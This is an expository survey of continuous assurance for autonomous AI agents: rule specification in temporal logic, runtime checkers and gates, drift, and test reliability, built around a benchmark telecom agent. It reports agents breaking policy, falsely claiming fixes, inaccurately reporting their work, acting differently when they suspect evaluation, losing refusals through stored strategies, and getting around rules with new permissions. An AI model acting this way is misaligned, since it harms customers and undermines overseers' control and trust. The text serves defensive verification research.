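# Continuous verification and assurance of autonomous AI agents

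## What continuous assurance of an AI agent means

Continuous assurance of an AI agent means showing, for as long as the agent is in use, that its behaviour stays within stated limits. An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools and take actions towards a goal with little supervision. For example, an agent with access to a billing system can change a customer's bill, whereas a chatbot can only produce text about it, which a person can ignore. Companies usually test an agent before release, and the result describes the system as it was on the day of the test. The agent then runs for months, during which the supplier may replace the model, the agent's memory fills up, and other people edit the databases it uses. Continuous assurance checks whether the original test result still holds after such changes.

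### A telephone company and one rule

One example is the simulated telephone company in the benchmark *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Its customer-service agent has thirteen tools, seven that read the company's records and six that change them. A second model plays the customer and operates a mock phone, for example by switching off airplane mode when the agent asks. Under the company's policy, a line loses service because the customer has an overdue bill or because the line's contract has ended. The agent may restore a line once the customer has paid every overdue bill, unless the line's contract has ended.

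The rule is short but easy to break because both kinds of suspension look the same to the customer. Suppose a customer reports having no service. The agent looks up the phone number, finds an overdue bill and sends a payment request, and the customer pays. The customer now expects the line to be restored, and in most such conversations that would be the right next step. To follow the rule, the agent must read one date in the line's record and act on it. The rule reaches the agent only as a sentence in its instructions, and the tools do not always enforce those instructions. According to the policy, for instance, the payment-request tool does not check whether a bill is overdue, so the agent must.

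The assessment therefore has to cover the whole deployment, not only the model. A deployment is one agent as actually run, including its model, instructions, tools, permissions and environment. At the telephone company, the deployment consists of the language model, the policy text, the thirteen tools, the right to alter customer records, and the databases and customers the agent interacts with. The same model selling airline tickets is a different deployment. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from first instruction to last action, and its trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

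### Bound, verification, monitoring and assurance

A bound is a stated limit on what an agent may do, such as "Never restore a line whose contract has ended", or a condition its behaviour must keep meeting, such as "Identify the customer before giving technical support".

Verification means checking that behaviour satisfies a bound, by proof, by testing or by examining recorded runs. Checking a recorded run is mechanical. For each call that restored a line, the checker compares the date of the call with the contract end date on record at that moment. A call made after the contract ended is a violation, even if the customer was pleased. A tester can also create a customer with an expired contract and see what the agent does. Proof has a narrower use. An engineer might prove that the software between the agent and the database will never pass on a restore call for a line whose contract has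 expired, but that proof would not show how the model itself behaves.

Monitoring takes place while the agent is serving real customers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly, as any measurement of a system after it enters at least partial operation. At the telephone company, a monitor might raise an alarm when the agent makes a restore call on an expired line, or earlier, when the agent promises the customer that service will return. A monitor can miss violations, and an alarm raised after a restore call has gone through does not undo the call.

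Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a deployment meets its bounds. A thousand clean traces provide very little assurance if they come from last year's model or if none of the customers in them had an expired contract. The evidence also has to be sound, and agent tests often are not. In the airline section of τ-bench, the predecessor of the telephone benchmark, 24 of the 50 original tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only the other 26. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 command-line tasks. It tested whether the benchmark's own grader reproduced the pass from the saved output, whether the answer came from traceable computation, whether the agent's report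 of its work was true, and whether five runs of the task agreed. Only 76 of the passes met all four criteria.

### Why one assessment goes out of date

Component-focused software testing rests on the assumption that correctness can be established before release. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails for agents, because their behaviour unfolds over long periods and can shift with memory, updates and changing workflows. It classifies 262 papers on validating agents, published up to March 2026. Of these, 105 deal mainly with evaluating behaviour and only 14 with whether a result stays valid over time. These counts do not measure the quality of the research.

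Assuring an agent is difficult even before anything has changed, partly because the agent may act differently each time it receives the same input. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They set the control for random choice to zero wherever the supplier allowed it, but small rounding differences and varying server load can still change how a run goes. Their measure of consistency for a single task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time; four successes in five give only 0.36. Averaged over tasks, consistency was low for every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, so greater capability has not so far made agents more repeatable.

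*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.4, with no added safeguard, four times on each of 43 telecom tasks in which it had to avoid a forbidden change. The agent passed 72% of single attempts but only 44% of the tasks on all four. If every task had carried the same risk of failure, it would have passed only about 27% of them on all four attempts, so the failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks. By these figures, the agent passed 19 tasks on all four attempts and the other 24 about half the time on average. A company that ran each task once would have recorded about a dozen passes on tasks that the same agent fails on another attempt. A failed task does not always involve a forbidden action, since leaving out a required step can also cause failure.

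GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, but newer models' results also vary between runs. Sediqin and colleagues ran agents including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol five times on Terminal-Bench and found that 27% to 42% of tasks, depending on the agent, passed in some runs and failed in others. The amount of variation is itself hard to measure. On a second benchmark, of professional tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed score band on 25% of 87 tasks in one series of repeated runs and on 46% of 50 of those same tasks in another, under identical settings. A pre-release result is therefore an estimate from a sample, and it takes statistical analysis to determine how strong a claim a given number of runs can support.

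The remaining causes are changes in the deployment or in how it meets a test. Drift is a change over time in an agent's behaviour or conditions from what was assessed.

Most operators rent their model from a supplier, who can alter it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or versioned names. Five document a name that stays fixed to one version, and two publish a central list of the version each general name currently points to. None lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe. DeepSeek kept a single name in service from May 2024 while moving the model behind it through several versions. Fixing the version helps, but the supplier can still change hidden instructions, safety filters, or the rules that route requests to different models. The operator also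 cannot keep a fixed version indefinitely, because providers retire versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026).

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two comparisons that bear on whether such changes matter in practice. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also repeated the same queries on the same version and found that the answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. This baseline is necessary because a difference no larger than a model's ordinary variation is not evidence of an update. Both studies tested models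 answering questions or conversing, so they show that behaviour can change under a stable name, but not how much a tool-using agent's actions change with it.

An agent's behaviour can also change without a new model, through what the agent stores. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software repairs and distil its experience into written strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the exercise and 54.4% with the strategies in its context, though nobody had attacked or retrained it. In a separate experiment, they gave models invented records of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, with the feedback each action had earned. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, chose the action that had scored well before over the one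 that served the customer or the company. The percentages should not be carried over to current agents, because the models are from 2025 and the records were written for the experiment. But the mechanism applies readily to the telephone company, where customers whose lines come back leave good ratings, and an agent that stores those ratings accumulates reasons to restore lines.

An agent's tools, permissions and surroundings also change, often because of people who don't know the agent exists. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a scenario in which an outside service changes the format of its replies and an agent's tool calls begin to fail. That failure is visible, but one would be harder to notice if the telephone company moved to a new records system that left the contract date out of its default reply. New permissions can also let the agent get around a rule. If it is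 given a tool for extending contracts, it can make an expired line eligible and then restore it, with no single call breaking the rule as written. Sometimes the surroundings change just because time passes. The benchmark's policy fixes the current date at 25 February 2025, but in a live company contracts expire every night.

How much such changes affect agents' performance is less clear. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed tool parameters, changed date formats and reordered fields, most models scored near the maximum for robustness, but these are only a few of the changes that agents encounter in service. *SKILL.nb* (2026) describes a more realistic test. It upgrades the code-hosting application GitLab from version 15.7 to 16.11 and to 18.9 but keeps the task data, so that a saved workflow is tested on the same tasks in changed software.

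The last reason is that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which, as Rao and colleagues note, raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. A suspicion is weaker than a measured effect, but this one applies to every result obtained in a simulation. One of the benchmark's customers is John Smith, with a phone number beginning 555, and a capable model would not need much more than that to guess that no real phone line was involved. If the guess changes what the agent does, the assessment was wrong about live behaviour from the start, and repeating it more often will not correct the error.

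### The precedent in cybersecurity and the working parts

Computer security faced a similar problem earlier. Many organisations used to inspect a system at fixed intervals and sign it off until the next inspection. Networks and attackers changed between inspections, so practice moved towards continuous monitoring of logs and alerts, repeated attacks by hired testers, and certificates that lapse unless an auditor renews them. Agents can be checked on a similar schedule, but they behave less predictably than conventional systems. A firewall with the same rules treats the same packet in the same way, and a repaired flaw in ordinary software usually stays repaired until somebody edits the code. Neither is true of agents. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models are still sensitive to how a request is worded, so a correction that works for one phrasing may fail for another.

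Keeping an agent within its bounds, and showing that it stays there, takes several parts. Someone first states the bounds precisely enough for software to check a run against them. A gate, which is software outside the model, then allows, refuses or escalates each proposed action before it takes effect. At the telephone company, it would check the contract date before any restore call reached the database. A monitor, which may be a program, a model or a person, watches live behaviour and raises alarms about what the gate lets through. The operator uses statistics to estimate from failure counts how often the agent fails and how long that estimate stays valid. A red team of people or models attacks the system with permission to find weaknesses that ordinary customers would not expose, and the operator updates the defences. When an agent breaks its bounds anyway, as several did in 2026, the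 operator has to contain the damage and find the cause. An assurance case is the structured argument that links a claim about the system to its evidence and assumptions, and the operator must revise it whenever any of these changes. Standards, certification and outside audits give customers and regulators reasons beyond the operator's word to rely on that argument.

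## Stating an agent's bounds so that its runs can be checked

A program can check a run against a bound only if the bound refers to things recorded in the trace. A person understands the telephone company's rule about expired contracts at once, but a program needs the rule stated as a condition on tool calls, the records they return and the order in which these occur.

### From a sentence to a formula

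The usual notation for order is temporal logic, which according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) has become the main specification language for agent plans. Three of its operators are enough here. "Always", written G, requires a condition to hold now and at every later step. "Eventually", written F, requires it to hold now or at some later step. "At some earlier point", written O, requires it to hold now or at some step before. With these, Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, writes the contract rule as

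G ∀ℓ ( e(ℓ) ⇒ G ¬Exec(resume(ℓ)) )

Under this rule, once the agent has received a record showing that a line's contract has ended, it never restores that line for the rest of the run. The first G applies the rule at every step of the run, and ∀ℓ applies it to every line ℓ mentioned in the run. The expression e(ℓ) is true at a step where a returned record shows that the contract for line ℓ has ended. The arrow means "if … then", the second G covers that step and all later ones, and ¬ means "not". Exec(resume(ℓ)) means that a call restoring line ℓ takes effect.

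The second G is easy to leave out. Without it, the formula would forbid a restoration only at the very step where the record arrives, and since the policy allows one tool call at a time, practically no run could break it. The same rule can also look backwards:

G ∀ℓ ( Exec(resume(ℓ)) ⇒ ¬O e(ℓ) )

The agent restores a line only if no record up to that point has shown an ended contract. The two versions always agree on a completed run.

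Neither formula matches the policy sentence exactly. An agent that restores a line without reading the line's record breaks neither formula, so Huang adds a separate rule that the agent must read the record first. If a colleague extended the contract halfway through the conversation, both formulas would still forbid the restoration, although the policy would now allow it.

Most bounds depend on the trace in this way. Kang and colleagues sorted 50 requirements from the telecom policy and its support manual by what a checker has to look at. Only one, a 2 GB cap on extra data, can be checked from the arguments of a single call. Another 22, including the contract rule, need the conversation or an earlier tool result, and the remaining 27 also require steps to happen in a set order. In the airline policy, 14 of 43 requirements can be checked from the arguments, because the booking call contains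 the whole reservation. A telecom call contains little more than an identifier. The design of a company's tools therefore affects which of its rules can be checked from a single call's arguments.

Bounds can also be written in the sentence pattern "When …, the agent shall …", which is a lighter form than logic. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) used this pattern to rewrite the reusable instructions that people give to agents. A model proposed the rules and human auditors corrected them, keeping each one linked to the passage it came from. The pattern separates the situation in which a rule applies from the behaviour it requires, so a rule gets neither a pass nor a fail if its situation never arises in a run. Across five agent set-ups on a public benchmark, the runs exercised only 39% to 46% of the rules on average. A model judged which rules each run had exercised, and on a sample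 it agreed with human judges about 89% of the time.

### Prohibitions, duties and three verdicts

The contract rule is a prohibition, so one forbidden call shows that the agent broke it. The same policy also contains duties. For example, after the agent restores a line, it must tell the customer to reboot the phone. The agent has not broken this rule if it has yet to mention rebooting and the conversation is still going, because its next message may contain the instruction.

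*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines three verdicts that a checker can give on an unfinished trace. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the property, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With only two verdicts, a checker would have to report an undecided property as true or false, and the operator could not tell whether a result was final.

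Bounds differ in which of these verdicts they can reach. "Identify the customer before giving technical support" starts as inconclusive and becomes satisfied for good once the agent has identified the customer, or violated for good if the agent gives support first. The contract rule can become violated, but until then it stays inconclusive for as long as the agent could still restore an expired line. "After every restoration, eventually tell the customer to reboot" stays inconclusive throughout an open-ended trace, because the agent can always give a missing instruction later and can always make a new restoration that requires another.

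If the run has a definite end, the assessor can check such a duty by waiting for the end and treating a missing instruction as a violation. Alternatively, the author can set a deadline, such as "before the agent's next tool call". Once the deadline passes, a finite trace can show that the agent failed.

Bauer and colleagues also show how to turn a formula into a small machine that reads a trace step by step and reports a violation at the first step where one is certain. The machine needs no model of the system it monitors. Model checking, which examines every possible execution, requires a precise description of the system beforehand, and nobody has one for an agent built on a large language model. However, the machine's result covers only the runs observed.

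### What a program that watches and halts can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes the limits of this kind of checking. It considers programs that observe a system's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy, as firewalls and most operating-system protections do. Such a program can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. The policy must judge each execution on its own, without reference to other possible executions. It must reject an unacceptable partial execution even if some continuation would make the whole acceptable, because the program cannot know whether that continuation will come. And every unacceptable execution must be detectable after finitely many steps.

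Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The enforcer needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every send in the second. The contract rule has the same structure, with an expired record in place of the file and a restoration in place of the message.

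Duties fall outside the class. In another of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. The enforcer can stop the seller from doing anything other than delivering it, but the seller can still do nothing at all. A program that can only refuse calls likewise cannot make an agent restore the line of a customer who has paid and is entitled to service. A program that can insert actions of its own, such as sending the reboot message, can carry out some duties. Adding a deadline does not always help. A limit on how many seconds a customer can go without service is a safety property, but halting the agent cannot enforce it because time keeps passing.

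Schneider's result also assumes that the enforcer observes every relevant action and that the system cannot tamper with the enforcer. In the file example, "send" has to cover every way of sending a message. If the telephone agent could also run a script against the database, a rule about the restore tool would not cover a restoration made by the script.

### What the assessor, the agent and the gate can observe

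Huang applies a similar analysis to agents, starting with the information available to an assessor, the agent and a gate. The assessor works after the run from the complete log, sometimes with data the agent never had, such as which fault the benchmark planted in the customer's phone. The agent decides from the text it has received and produced so far. The gate, which is software that can refuse a call before it takes effect, has that same text plus the call the agent is proposing.

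The forward-looking version of the contract rule suits the assessor, because the steps that determine whether the agent ever restores the line have not yet happened when the record arrives. The gate can enforce the backward-looking version if it keeps the history. The rule "run a diagnostic after every repair" cannot be rewritten for the gate, because refusing calls cannot make the agent run a diagnostic.

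Huang then proves a simple limit. If two runs give a checker exactly the same input, but the bound holds in only one of them, the checker must return the same verdict for both and so is wrong about one. Only more information would help, however clever the checker is. Conversely, if runs that look the same to the checker never differ on whether the bound holds, a correct rule for reaching the verdict exists, though the proof does not show how to compute it.

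Because of this limit, the formula above covers only what the record showed, not whether the contract had actually ended. Suppose a contract ended this morning but the database will not show it until tonight. If the agent restores the line at noon, the trace is identical to one in which the contract is still running, so a checker that reads only the trace cannot distinguish the two cases. The formula is equivalent to "Never restore a line whose contract has actually ended" only if the records are up to date and available to the agent.

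*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened a Vietnamese bank's new customers against a United Nations sanctions list, in a trial where its decisions had no effect. A faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, and the agent missed two matches. The agent would still have complied with a rule requiring it to screen every customer, because it had screened them all, though under the wrong names.

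### A test on 456 telecom runs

Huang tried several kinds of checker on 456 published runs of the telecom benchmark, four for each of 114 tasks. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so the failure rates do not describe current agents, but the comparison between checkers is more likely to still apply.

| Check, in the order added | Runs it flagged | Runs no other check flagged | Running total |
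|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 231 | 7 | 231 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 95 | 391 |
| Check of the agent's stated grounds | 117 | 5 | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | 183 | 6 | 407 |

The benchmark's scoring looks mainly at outcomes. In one run that it passed, the agent read that a contract had ended on 31 January 2025, took the customer's payment, restored the line anyway and later transferred the customer to a human. The scoring required only the transfer. The rule checker, which tests the whole trace against twenty audited rules, found the forbidden restoration there and in 29 other runs, and the benchmark had rewarded 22 of the 30. (The rule checker's total leaves out a formatting rule that the agent broke in 452 runs.)

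The agent broke the rule in 30 of the 32 runs where an expired contract appeared in the record. Its violation rate across all 456 runs is under 7%, which understates the problem because the rule did not apply in most of them.

An agent can also obey every rule and still act against its own information. In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for two dollars. It had checked the usage and the price, as the rules require. To catch such cases, Huang proposes recording which observations each action depends on and rejecting the action if any of them no longer holds. The experiment used a simpler substitute with two tests. One flagged any purchase of extra data made before a reading showed that the allowance was used up, and the other flagged any claim to have fixed the fault without a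 healthy diagnostic after the agent's last change. Most of the flags were for unsupported claims of success, which appeared in 112 runs.

The early-warning monitor scores a run while it is still in progress. Huang trained it on the benchmark's pass and fail labels, and it largely repeated them. It flagged 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark had failed, compared with about 93 expected by chance, but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. A version trained on the contract rule caught 22 of the 30, though 42 of its 64 alarms were false. Because the first monitor was trained on the benchmark's labels, its agreement with the benchmark does not independently confirm either.

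No check flagged the remaining 49 runs, but they may still have broken the policy, because each of the four checks tests for only one kind of failure. The twenty rules are also only one reading of the policy. They omit, for example, the ban on inventing information and the limit of one bill awaiting payment per customer, which are both among the 50 requirements that Kang and colleagues extracted. Huang had a second program written from the same rule texts, and its results matched the first program's on every rule in every run. This is good evidence that the code is correct, but it does not test whether the rules match the policy.

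Not all of the 407 flagged runs are proven failures. Only the monitor's alarm flagged six of them, and its threshold was chosen after the labels were known. Four of the rules also use information about the planted fault that the agent did not have.

### Who writes the bounds

None of these checks can run until someone writes the rules, and researchers have often skipped this step. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety. Of these, 61% stated no requirements, and another 24% stated only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The benchmarks with checkable requirements all concerned agents for a particular business, which have few enough tasks and tools to list.

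A company draws an agent's bounds from several sources. Tuan and Sanyal illustrate this with an agent that helps a financial firm detect money laundering. The human role it fills determines its permissions, so it may flag transactions and file reports but not approve loans. Regulation adds further limits. For example, the agent must never tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious-activity report. The firm itself chooses how far the agent may act without approval. Turning published standards into such limits is a separate task. The operator has a strong reason to do this work carefully, because it is often liable for the agent's mistakes. In the sanctions case, Vietnamese law holds the bank, not the software supplier, responsible for a missed match.

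Many rules are easy to enforce once someone has written them down. Hong and colleagues analysed three benchmarks with explicit requirements and judged that conventional software could enforce 74% of the requirements, nearly all through simple checks. This is consistent with only one telecom rule in 50 being checkable from a call's arguments alone, because a conventional check can also look up a record before it allows the call. The contract rule needs only such a lookup.

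### How accurately models translate policy into rules

Writing formulas by hand is slow, so developers increasingly ask models to do it. Published accuracy figures range from under 10% to over 95%, largely because the tests differ. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) cites a 2023 system that exceeded 95%, and *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports about 90% for two existing tools on short, regular sentences with abstract placeholders. Accuracy is much lower when the formula must use the names of a particular system. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, produced a formula with the right meaning 8.3% of the time, or 14.7% after five worked examples. Most often, it went wrong by writing valid logic about things that were not in the context it was given. At the telephone company, that might be a rule about a "contract expired" flag when the records hold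 only a date. Such a rule would never apply, so a check would report zero violations even if the agent had broken the intended rule.

Software can catch a badly formed formula, but not a well-formed one with the wrong meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), added checks and examples raised the share of well-formed output from a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10% to 93%, but only about 40% of the output had the right meaning. Newer models do much better on clearly structured requirements. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), they were at or near perfect on most of the benchmark within a few attempts, and did best when the trigger, the response and the period covered were plain. Some of the remaining errors closely resembled correct formulas, as the contract rule does with one G missing. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL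 Translation* (2026) found that success falls as formulas get longer and their time conditions nest more deeply, while the length of the original sentence has a less consistent effect.

Based on this evidence, a current model would probably translate the contract rule correctly. The rule "Try your best to resolve the issue before transferring the user" is harder to translate, because no formula can express it until a person decides what counts as trying.

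Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tested automatic translation on a whole policy of 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Gemini 3 Pro translated the policy into Cedar, a language for access control. A conventional program then checked the Cedar rules for malformed code and contradictions, and another model judged whether their meaning matched the policy. When applied to recorded runs of ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent with the benchmark's default tools had tried to write to a record. The block rate does not show whether the agents broke the policy every time they wrote or the rules also block legitimate work. The study measured how much of the policy the rules covered, but not whether the agent could still do its job.

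Over-strict rules are hard to notice because, as Schneider's analysis shows, forbidding more never breaks a safety property. A rule that blocked every action would therefore pass any test that only counts violations. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers respond to overly narrow rules by switching the protection off. Their system also cannot yet express rules that depend on order, which make up more than half of the telecom list, because Cedar evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones.

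A translated rule therefore needs testing like any other code. Schneider recommends deriving consequences from it and trying it on particular scenarios. For the contract rule, an engineer would need at least one trace it should reject and one legitimate restoration it should accept. *Safe Autoformalization* instead generates many candidate formulas and searches them for sufficient conditions and necessary conditions for the original sentence. An agent that obeyed "Never restore any line" would also comply with the contract rule, for example, but that condition is far stricter than the rule. A reviewer can see from the gap between the sufficient and necessary conditions how much of the sentence's meaning is still unsettled.

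### Harms that nobody specified

Even a perfect translation of a policy covers only what its writers thought of. Huang gives the example of someone who misleads an agent with true facts selected to create a false impression. The agent breaks no rule and the facts remain true, but no check in the study tests for what the source left out. Some harms also show up only when runs are compared. If an agent treats two customers differently because of an irrelevant detail, each trace may look acceptable on its own.

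One response is to learn new rules from observed behaviour, but the learned rules can endorse the agent's mistakes. In Huang's runs the agent restored expired lines in 30 of 32 cases, so a program that inferred rules from those traces could classify restoring them as correct. Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) study a related risk in *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, where a model revises a driving controller's operating rules when they no longer match test results. In their illustration, a car 4.2 units behind another fails the test and one 4.0 units behind passes, so the model changes the rule to accept only distances below 4.1. The new rule favours driving closer to the car in front because the test measures lane keeping and not collision risk. Gaaloul and colleagues treat any revised rule as a hypothesis about where the system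 can operate, not as permission to widen its limits.

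## Checking each action before it takes effect

Software that can check a bound on a recorded run can often check the same bound on a live run, before the agent's next action takes effect. A gate does this, so it can prevent a forbidden restoration instead of reporting it afterwards.

### One call through a gate

At the telephone company, a customer has paid an overdue bill, and the agent decides to restore the line. At this point the model has only written the name of the restore tool and the identifier of a line. The company's records don't change until other software reads that text and makes the call, so the gate can still intervene.

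The gate looks up the contract rule for the restore tool and reads the contract end date from the line's record. If the contract is still running, the gate allows the tool call and the tool restores the line. If the contract has ended, the gate blocks the call and the agent receives an error message. The agent can then explain the problem or transfer the customer. The company may want an employee to decide some cases, for example when a customer has renewed the contract but the record does not show it yet. In those cases, the gate holds the call until the employee approves or rejects it.

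The gate writes a log entry whatever the verdict. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) says the entry should contain the time, the verdict and the reason, the result of each check, the versions of the rules and software in use, a fingerprint of the input, and any reviewer's decision. An investigator can later use the versions to establish which rule was in force. Under this scheme, a missing entry counts as an operational failure, not as paperwork to complete afterwards.

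A gate also needs a rule for inconclusive checks. If a record comes back without its contract date, a gate that looks for an expired date will not find one and might allow the restoration. Zabolotnii proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a written policy under which an action goes ahead only if every mandatory check passes. An unknown result blocks the action, as a failed one does, and the agent must retry, use another component, hand over to a person, wait or stop.

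### Combining several checks

Some gates add the results of their checks into one risk score instead. Suppose check *i* returns *m*ᵢ = 1 if it finds a problem and 0 if it does not. The gate gives each check a positive weight *w*ᵢ and refuses the call when

Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold. Zabolotnii found an example in one vendor's documentation with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. With these settings no single problem can stop a call, however serious it is, because even the largest weight falls short of the threshold.

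Zabolotnii proves when a scoring gate makes the same decisions as a strict gate, which refuses a call if any check finds a problem. Provided that each check is the only one to find a problem in at least one case, the two gates agree on every case exactly when τ is no larger than the smallest weight, because any single problem is then enough for a refusal. If τ is larger, the scoring gate admits a call whose only problem carries the smallest weight. In a test on 87 forbidden file changes by a coding agent, the scoring gate admitted 80 with the vendor's settings and none with a threshold chosen afterwards to fit the cases. The strict gate also admitted none. The scoring gate therefore works only when its settings prevent a good result on one check from offsetting a bad result on another.

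### Three gates and their tests

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The trigger is a proposed transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's verified family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or tell the model to reconsider, though this last option leaves the decision with the model. The checks are ordinary program functions that receive the user's request and the run so far. AgentSpec applies them before an action, after its result comes back, and when the agent finishes the task.

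Agent-C focuses on the sequence of an agent's actions, and it checks each call while the model is still writing it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose agent must identify a customer before looking up an order. The developer writes this as a "before" rule, which also requires that the identification succeeded and that the customer owns the order. The developer also supplies functions that read the shop's current records without changing them.

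When the model has written a complete call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for a way to make all the formulas true at once, then determines whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C deletes the call back to the start of the tool's name and has the model write another. After a set number of failures, the model receives an error message instead. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace has complied so far, any call Agent-C releases keeps it compliant. Agent-C cannot rewind closed models such as GPT-5 because their suppliers do not expose enough of the writing process, so it has to prompt them again from the beginning. The proof still holds for these models, but on a small open model, rewinding used 40% to 54% less output text than prompting again.

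*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, which checks whether an agent follows four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. The agent needs consent before it processes personal data for purposes such as marketing. It may use data only for purposes the company has declared, and only as much as those purposes need. It may not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for it to be erased. The company supplies the list of purposes, the data each one needs, and the purpose of each tool.

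An agent's messages and tool arguments are free text, so C-Trace first labels each event with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves. It then checks the run so far against the four rules and forwards, redacts or blocks the event. Consent counts only if the company's consent system has recorded it. If a customer tells the agent that they agreed to marketing yesterday, the trace gains a message but no consent record, so C-Trace blocks the marketing email.

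| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 750 risky coding requests, household-robot tasks and 8 driving scenarios | 165 customer-service tasks and 34 attempts to make the agent break policy | 1,600 attack dialogues and 400 legitimate ones, across four agents |
| Violations without the gate | Robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous tasks, depending on the hazard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke policy in 7% of shop tasks and 30% of airline tasks | Up to 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type |
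| Violations with the gate | No hazardous robot tasks | None | None with perfect labels; up to 12% of attacks with one data label in ten missing |
| Legitimate work | Safe robot tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | Sonnet 4.5's shop tasks completed within policy rose from 76.5% to 80.5% | No legitimate dialogue blocked with perfect labels; up to 16% with 10% over-labelling |
| Added time | 1 to 3 milliseconds per check, plus any wait for a person | Average task took 480 seconds instead of 333 (Qwen3-32B) | 1.8 microseconds per event for the rule checks |

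The zeros in the table do not all mean the same thing. For AgentSpec's main tests, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the benchmark's own descriptions of each risk, so the results show that the language can express such rules, but not that the rules would catch an unforeseen danger. The coding test was also less clear-cut than the robot test. The agent proposed a program for 422 of the 750 risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The reported detection rate of over 90% fits these counts if one excludes two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the requested flaw. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs that might leak secrets indirectly, for instance through their running time.

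Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules from a tenth of the coding cases, and those rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the rest. Some rules protected only the files named in the examples. For the robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

Agent-C's perfect compliance follows from its proof, so the results on attacks and completed tasks are more informative. In the 17 shop scenarios that Kamath and colleagues wrote as attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a gate carried out the forbidden goal in five. One customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase, and the model tried to send it there although its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C in place, the model refused and passed the customer to a human. The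 rise in completed tasks is harder to interpret because the measure excludes tasks finished by breaking a rule. Part of the rise may therefore come from tasks that the unguarded agent also finished, but in a forbidden way.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two gates using the same policies and an agent built on Qwen3-32B. With AgentSpec, the agent complied with the policies in 84% of shop tasks and 79% of airline tasks. However, it completed 39% of airline tasks within policy, slightly more than the 36% it completed with Agent-C. The researchers argue that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the state of the tools. But its checks are ordinary program functions, so other engineers might have written rules that caught more violations.

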